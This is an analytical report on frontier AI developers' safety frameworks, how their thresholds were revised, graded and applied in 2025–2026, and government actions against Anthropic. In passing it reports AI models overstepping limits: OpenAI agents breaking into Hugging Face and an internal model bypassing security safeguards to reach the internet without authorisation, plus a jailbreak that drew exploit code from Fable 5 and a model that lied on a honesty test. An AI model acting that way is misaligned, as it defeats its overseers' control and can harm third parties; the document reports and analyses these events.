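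Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin by listing decisions that had been expensive for the company, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology questions very aggressively. Mowshowitz agrees that the cost was substantial. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic cares about the risks, but weaker evidence that it would stop altogether, which could cost it far more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He instead wants legislation to limit the speed of development.

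In the inequality V + A > E, E is large for a developer that halts alone, because its rivals keep advancing. Anthropic's old pledge to halt may therefore have been unlikely to hold if tested, but it did raise A, because breaking it would have been embarrassing. Anthropic can now continue in the same circumstances without breaking its word.

Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves. It must then at least match their precautions.

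Neither commitment applies when several rivals are close behind and one of them is careless, which is the case that most worries advocates of a pause. If there were four such rivals, and each had an independent 70% chance of giving Anthropic strong evidence of its own precautions, the chance that all four would do so would be 24%. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether either commitment applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but nobody could show that it had broken that promise.

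The two companies' clauses also have different defaults. OpenAI's safeguards remain in force unless it can point to a rival's behaviour, whereas Anthropic must delay only if it can establish something about its rivals. Uncertainty about rivals therefore favours caution under OpenAI's clause and continued development under Anthropic's. However, if Anthropic's main justification for going ahead is that rivals pose similar risks, its board and the trust must both approve the risk report.

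### What the revisions show about commitment

Anthropic records its revisions in more detail than most developers, which makes it easier to ask whether it was learning or retreating.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Longest interval between full evaluations raised from three months to six | Frequent deadlines left less time for thorough tests |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels |
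| May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from the threats its ASL-3 security must withstand | Theft by a few employees adds little to the main risks |
| February 2026 | No more pledge to pause alone | One developer cannot make the industry safe |
| July 2026 | Narrower definition of AI that dramatically speeds up AI research | The limit should capture progress that is likely to keep accelerating |

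Each reason is plausible, but some of the changes came at awkward times. The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic released its first model under the ASL-3 standard. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that it had. Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy. For the reasons given in Section 2, loosening a policy just before a major release should make outsiders doubt a company's commitment.

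Other evidence suggests that Anthropic did not revise its limits only to avoid crossing them. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and in July it began requiring itself to disclose redactions. The July definition made the research threshold harder to meet, yet Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold. If it had only wanted to avoid crossing its limits, it would probably have revised the definition again. The record is consistent with a company that wants to give honest warnings but does not want those warnings to force it to stop.

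### Grading the documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of 12 developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, turned those industries' practices into 65 weighted criteria. They scored each developer on each criterion and gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score.

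Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if it copied the best practice found in the industry on every criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 28% |

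A developer could improve its governance considerably by copying its peers. Only Anthropic documented a position resembling a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit. Copying would help much less with risk analysis, because no developer does it well. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition.

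Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification. Unless a developer lists its changes and explains them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a weaker commitment. They noted that developers often say they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing, and that several measure their risk against competitors', which can lead to risk creep.

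The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index used 37 indicators, which covered not only documents but also tests of models, military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers, among other things. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. One of the experts was Robert Trager, who ran the experiments on empty threats with Lynn Vavreck. Anthropic got a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D.

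Both assessments ranked Anthropic first but found its framework well short of their standards. The index grades frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI's audit, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it might seem. The index's B− and the audit's 34% are not directly comparable, because the audit measures frameworks against established practice in high-risk industries, while the index's experts chose their own weights.

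The institute also campaigns. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed its October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. In November 2026 it published a statement condemning Anthropic for pursuing AI that can build itself and demanding limits on the company's political influence, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Its views may make the grades harsher overall, but they don't seem to have distorted the ranking, since Anthropic had come top four months earlier.

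Scoring a company's framework does not show what the company does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and say they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A firm could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or take precautions that it never promised. In its first year under its own policy, Anthropic finished one set of evaluations three days late and, in others, did not use some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The public learned this because Anthropic reported it, and could not have learned it from the policy. The index comes closer to measuring what companies do, but it relies partly on their own answers to a questionnaire.

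### Why "meaningful uplift" resists measurement

Developers use "uplift" to mean the extra help that a model gives someone trying to do harm. It is the difference between the person's chance of succeeding with the model and their chance without it. The chance without the model is harder for a tester to observe, because it depends on what else the person might use.

OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. If the comparison group could use today's other models instead, a dangerous new model could show almost no uplift. A fixed baseline prevents risk from creeping up this way, but it becomes harder to recreate every year because testers have to find people who can work without newer AI and make sure that they do.

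Testers also cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use harmless tasks that require some of the same skills. They must then argue how much success at those tasks reveals about the ability to make a weapon. Even with a good substitute task, a trial needs many participants. If 5% of novices complete a laboratory task with ordinary tools and 10% complete it with the model, a trial would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. A developer that updates its models every few months could hardly repeat such a trial for each update.

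Even a completed trial wouldn't settle what "meaningful" means. If the success rate rose from 5% to 10%, the developer could say that it rose by only five percentage points, and a critic could say that it doubled. The highest limits are even harder to test. One of Anthropic's is AI that lets a well-funded team do without a world-leading specialist. There may be only a few hundred such specialists, so no trial could recruit enough teams to test that limit directly, and the company has to rely on expert judgement.

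### What a quantified threshold would look like

Stelling and colleagues want developers to begin with the maximum risk they will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. The developer would then choose a measurable sign of danger and pair it with a measurable standard for its safeguards. A simple version would estimate the extra catastrophic attacks per year as

N × u × (1 − s)

Here N is the number of people who would try to use the model for an attack each year, u is the increase in each person's chance of success, and s is the share of attempts that the safeguards stop. If N is 200 and u is 0.0005, the model would add one attack every ten years without safeguards. If the developer had promised that the model would add no more than one every thousand years, its safeguards would have to stop 99% of attempts.

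Nobody knows N, however, so a developer could choose a convenient figure. If N were 20, for example, safeguards that stopped 90% would be enough. A developer that uses the word "acceptable" makes the same guess without stating it, but one that used N would have to publish its figure, and others could challenge it.

Anthropic already has one numerical threshold, for automated AI research. It is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities advance by two years of normal progress in one year and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If the computing power and efficiency behind AI normally combine to grow ninefold a year, doubling the rate of progress would mean growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

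METR, an independent organisation that tests AI capabilities, tried to measure the pace in an 11-week investigation. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That range includes the limit of 2, so METR could not determine whether Anthropic was above or below it. Benchmark scores are also just one measure of progress, and the definition requires a judgement about what caused the acceleration.

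In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it had plausibly already crossed the threshold by then. Five days later, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall progress and what it expected of future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The number did not prevent a disagreement, but it gave METR a specific claim to test. A limit such as "significantly help" would have been much harder to test.

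## What AI developers did when thresholds were reached

Since early 2025, several AI developers have reached one of their own limits, come close to one, or stopped work for reasons that no published limit covered. The relevant questions for each episode are whether the company had declared the limit beforehand, whether the model reached it, what the company had promised, what it did, what it gave up by doing so, and whether anyone outside the company checked. The record comes mostly from the companies, so a developer that crossed a limit and told nobody would not appear in it.

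### Alarms and precautions in 2025

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help someone make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, rivals were rushing out their own models and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than 61 billion dollars. He delayed the release for almost a week to run tests.

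If the model had reached the ASL-3 limit, Anthropic's policy would have required stronger safeguards. If those weren't ready, the company could have weakened the model or postponed it. Its staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a week late. The delay was short, but Amodei called the decision painful. The public learned of it only months later, so publicity probably wasn't the motive.

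Google had set an early-warning alert for cyberattacks below its actual limit, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a document describing the model and its tests. In it, Google reported that the model had passed the alert and that revisions in the next few months might reach the limit. Google said it had sped up its work on safeguards and was putting its response plan in place.

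Google kept the model available, which was consistent with an alert meant to prompt preparation. Such an alert is sensible when models improve in small steps, provided it is set far enough below the limit. If the alert is at 70 points and the limit at 100, a developer whose updates add 10 points each has three releases in which to prepare, but a single 40-point update would leave it no chance to prepare.

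Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards in place. The company had not established that the model had crossed the biological weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. Newman and colleagues list the added protections as defences against universal jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards on almost any subject) and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

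A developer that acts on suspicion avoids a long argument about whether its model has crossed an imprecise threshold. It can also respond more easily, because it can add safeguards and still release the model. Anthropic did what its policy required, though it had narrowed the policy's security standard eight days earlier. Its own staff decided which safeguards the model needed.

### Three disputed releases

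The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has accused three developers of breaking their own frameworks. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sets out the complaints on the watchdog's behalf and reports the companies' replies.

The complaint against xAI is the easiest to judge because the company set a numerical threshold, which left little to dispute except which models the rule covered. In August 2025, xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that this exemption makes little sense because a model that carries out tasks on its own may pose a greater danger of escaping control.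 xAI broke its rule unless the rule already exempted coding models.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as its first model at the "High" level for cyberattacks. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded much later in the report that they might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI defended itself by saying that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability.

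Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguard may never apply, because it depends on an ability nobody can measure well. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it, but a company that drafts a safety framework also decides what its clauses mean.

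The third complaint concerns Google's update of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, on 12 February 2026. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said that Google had also carried out additional evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

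That suspicion is plausible but unproven. If Google ran the additional evaluations before launch, it may have kept its promise to test and failed only to publish the results. An independent auditor could have settled this in a day by checking the records.

These disputes all concern releases that went ahead, but a company can also avoid a dispute by concluding that its model is below the limit. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But his account suggests that a severe automatic response can make the measurement less trustworthy, especially when the company that would have to carry out the response also does the measuring.

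### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" level

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

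On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. Later that month, OpenAI announced that it had also paused the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. It formally classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, restricting the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

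Whether OpenAI complied with the framework depends on when the obligation to halt development began. If it began on 7 August, OpenAI did less than the framework required, because it stopped only some of the work. OpenAI could answer that the obligation began when it confirmed the level on 1 September, and that it had specified the safeguards by then. But under that interpretation, a company could postpone a halt by taking longer to confirm that one was due.

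The framework also did not specify which safeguards would end a halt, so OpenAI had to decide on them while it was waiting to release the model. In the same month, it announced that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI may have chosen good safeguards, but nobody outside the company had agreed beforehand what would be good enough. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra before its release, according to The Next Web, but the results appeared on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch.

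The declared limit was only one possible reason for the August pauses. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so OpenAI would have had good reason to tighten its controls even without a framework. Astra is still the best example of a developer publicly announcing that it had reached its highest level and slowing down around that time, but it is weak evidence that the limit alone would have been enough to cause the pauses.

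### Restraint that no declared limit required

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. This was before any developer had published a framework. Such a decision can be sincere and expensive, but it gives outsiders little idea of what the company will do next time.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 seems to have been another such decision. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* recounts that Anthropic limited access to a group that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It wanted organisations that maintain critical software to fix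 the flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic justified the restriction by citing the damage the model could do, which is easier for outsiders to understand than a score on an internal test.

OpenAI stopped a much larger share of its work in September 2026. Business Standard reports that the company paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to gain unauthorised internet access, and that it said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

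In both cases, the problem was a model's behaviour, whereas OpenAI's published levels mainly describe capabilities. An incident is also harder to explain away than a test result. Staff had seen the model do something it was not supposed to do, so nobody had to estimate whether the model helped an attacker "meaningfully". Declared capability limits had led developers to add safeguards or restrict some functions, and sometimes to slow down, but OpenAI's broadest stoppage came after a model misbehaved.

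Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is harder to classify. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, or longer if Anthropic was dissatisfied with its progress on safety. He said no incident had caused the delay. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic had used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

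Twenty days earlier, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold may have influenced the delay, but the policy required a delay only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Nobody could therefore have accused Anthropic of breaking its policy if it had started training in November, and the delay does not commit it to the same restraint when it meets the next threshold.

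Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using that model in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as a first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

The amount of progress a company loses depends heavily on how long it waits before using a new model in its own research. Suppose a company would normally take 120 days to develop its next model, and its newest model makes research twice as fast as the previous one did. Using the older model for the first 14 days would lose the company 7 days of progress, or about 6% of the cycle. A 60-day wait would lose it 30 days, and a 90-day wait would lose it 45. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. For now, the wait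 may be useful mainly as a rule that others can check, since an evaluator with access to the company's records could see when staff started using a new model. The company still has to decide which models advance the frontier.

### A line held against a customer

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over two uses of Claude that its terms for American defence agencies had always prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on these two uses. Amodei argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

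Neither side disputed most of these facts, which appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order also shows that the limits gave Anthropic little control. They existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could not alter the model or shut it down once it was running on military systems. It would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak or a witness.

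On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would either designate the company a risk to the military supply chain, which would cut it off from defence work, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

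At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence.

Hegseth's demand was compellence in Schelling's terms, because he wanted Anthropic to give up a position it already held. The demand also lacked an assurance that Anthropic would be spared if it complied. The government later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, and the judge, Rita Lin, took this as conceding that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared the company. Anthropic had little reason to yield if the Pentagon would distrust it either way, though it could not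 have known in February what the government would later argue.

Making the dispute public probably hindered compromise on both sides. The private negotiations had been respectful, and on 4 March, after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and might quietly have made a deal afterwards. The government denied this, saying it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. If Lin was right, the episode resembles Kurizaki's model, in which a leader finds it harder to concede to a public demand than to a private one.

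Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had not given it a chance to respond before acting. She also held that the law in her case concerned sabotage by an adversary, and that this did not describe Anthropic. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

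On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. It accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

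The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of wide importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

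A limit built into a model is more credible than one written into a contract, because the customer cannot simply ignore it. But if the September ruling stands, building in a limit will also give the Pentagon grounds under this law to exclude the supplier.

There is a reasonable case against letting a supplier draw such lines at all. The America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government, which it summarises in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. The institute argued that officials accountable to the president and the public should decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier able to withhold or restrict important technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend to sabotage anything.

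Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, agrees with Anthropic's two limits and calls the designation an abuse of power, but thinks Congress should set the rules because a new chief executive could quietly revise a contract and public shareholders may not want to pay for a principle. Gantt also worries that a private limit reduces the pressure for legislation, but acknowledges that in this case the refusal drew public attention to the issue. Few people would have heard of it if the Pentagon had quietly accepted the terms.

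Anthropic's refusal could not by itself stop the Pentagon from using AI for the two purposes, just as a developer that pauses alone cannot stop its rivals from training. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. Anthropic could keep its own model out of such work only by giving up the contract.

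### Which acts were costly signals

How much an act of restraint reveals about a company depends on what the company gave up, whether it could have avoided that loss, and whether it gained something in return.

| Case | Declared limit? | Reached? | Promised response | What the company did | Cost | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Yes | No | Safeguards, or a weaker or later model | Tested, then released | Almost a week | Own tests |
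| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Yes | Only the early alert | Preparation | Speeded up safeguards | Small | Own tests |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes | Could not rule it out | ASL-3 safeguards | Added them | Moderate | Own decision |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Yes | Yes, by its test score | No deployment | Released | None | Watchdog complaint |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Yes | Treated as High | Safeguards, scope disputed | Released with some | Small | Watchdog complaint |
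| Deep Think update, February 2026 | Yes, a duty to retest | Disputed | New evaluations | Released; says it retested | Small | Watchdog complaint |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Apparently not | Not applicable | None | Restricted access | Lost sales | Officials briefed beforehand |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Halt until safeguards are specified | Partial pauses, restricted release | Weeks of work | British government tests |
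| OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Not applicable | None | Stopped training; shelved a release | Lost time and a product | Company's own account |
| Anthropic's November 2026 delay | Yes, for automated research | Yes | Delay only with a clear lead | Delayed at least six weeks | Disputed | METR reviewed the risks, not the delay |
| Military uses of Claude, February 2026 | Yes | The customer demanded them | Refusal | Refused | Defence business | Two courts |

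Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was the clearest costly signal. The company knew the threatened punishment three days in advance and could have tried to avoid it by deleting two clauses. It risked an agreement worth up to $200 million, and it told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation.

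The estimate of several billion came from a company seeking a court order, which had every reason to stress the damage. The March injunction prevented much of that damage, and the fight also won Anthropic admirers. Even so, a company interested only in appearances would have had less risky ways to get good publicity than provoking a president who could order every federal agency to drop it. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for these two limits, but weaker evidence that it would halt a model, because losing one customer, even a very large one, does not let a rival overtake it in research.

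OpenAI's September pause was also expensive, and OpenAI could have avoided some of the expense. But a company whose model has just bypassed its security has to do some of this work anyway, if only to protect itself from lawsuits and regulators. The pause therefore shows that OpenAI took the failure seriously, but not that it would hold back a model that had passed every test. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat stronger evidence of restraint, since OpenAI gave up a product before any customers were harmed.

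No incident forced Anthropic's six-week delay, which should make it more informative than a forced one. Amodei called it substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up half of it. But OpenAI had also been slowing down that autumn, so Anthropic was probably risking less than it would have in the spring.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after it became a public company, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This does not prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. The shares had fallen below their initial price the week before, and one day's trading in a newly listed company can reflect many things, including Amodei's call for rules that would also slow his competitors. But if investors reward a delay,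 a company that cared nothing about safety might announce one too, and the announcement would be weak evidence of its intentions.

The restricted release of Mythos Preview fits the self-interested reading better than most cases do. Reason points out that companies want to look responsible to the public, that a restricted release makes it harder for rivals to copy a model, and that the group with access amounts to a cartel that could shut out smaller competitors. Anthropic also gained politically. By 17 April, less than two months after Trump's order, Amodei was discussing Mythos with senior White House officials in talks the court record describes as "productive and constructive".

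However, the group included Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals, which would be an odd choice if Anthropic were trying to keep the model from its closest competitors. Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone else and paid for some of the security work. It could have cared about the danger and also seen the commercial advantage, so a selfish motive does not show that the safety motive was false.

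Restraint that brought a company neither praise nor advantage would distinguish the sincere reading from the self-interested one. Anthropic's delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes closest, because the company made the decision privately and under commercial pressure, but the delay lasted only a week. On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for rules their rivals must follow. Self-interested companies would be expected to do this, but so would a sincere company that feared being overtaken. A company's sincerity would be easier to judge from the details of its request, such as whether it supported rules that would have stopped one of its own releases.

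## How governments have enforced limits on AI developers

In June 2026, the American government forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, although they had not crossed a limit set by any law or published rule. Months later, Anthropic and OpenAI asked for rules that would bind their rivals.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In spring 2026 the White House had first asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no concrete threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but its relations with the government were already poor because of the Pentagon dispute.

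On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work and released Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak for Fable 5. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

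The two sides give different accounts of what happened next. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said the government asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be true if Amodei heard the warning but thought the flaw was minor. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another motive, a suspicion that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos. Fixing Fable 5's safeguards would not have addressed that concern.

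At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

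Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, which Amodei had called for in an essay days earlier, but it wanted that power to come from a statute with a transparent process.

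Anthropic's later tests supported its objection. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic was not a neutral tester, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government might still reasonably have feared that a trick that worked on simple flaws would work on harder ones, and it made its decision before anyone had run these tests.

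Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let certain trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, saying that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

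Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick said he lifted the controls because Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no hearing or appeal.

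### Is using a chatbot an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein (2026) says in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Lutnick's order was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

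The letter cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, which makes it an odd basis for an order covering all foreigners.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. The user never receives the model's weights, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover. The department could reply that foreign developers can extract much of a model's ability by training their own models on its output. The essay counters that engineers can also, with difficulty, work out a program's source code from the finished program, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States don't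 cover finished programs.

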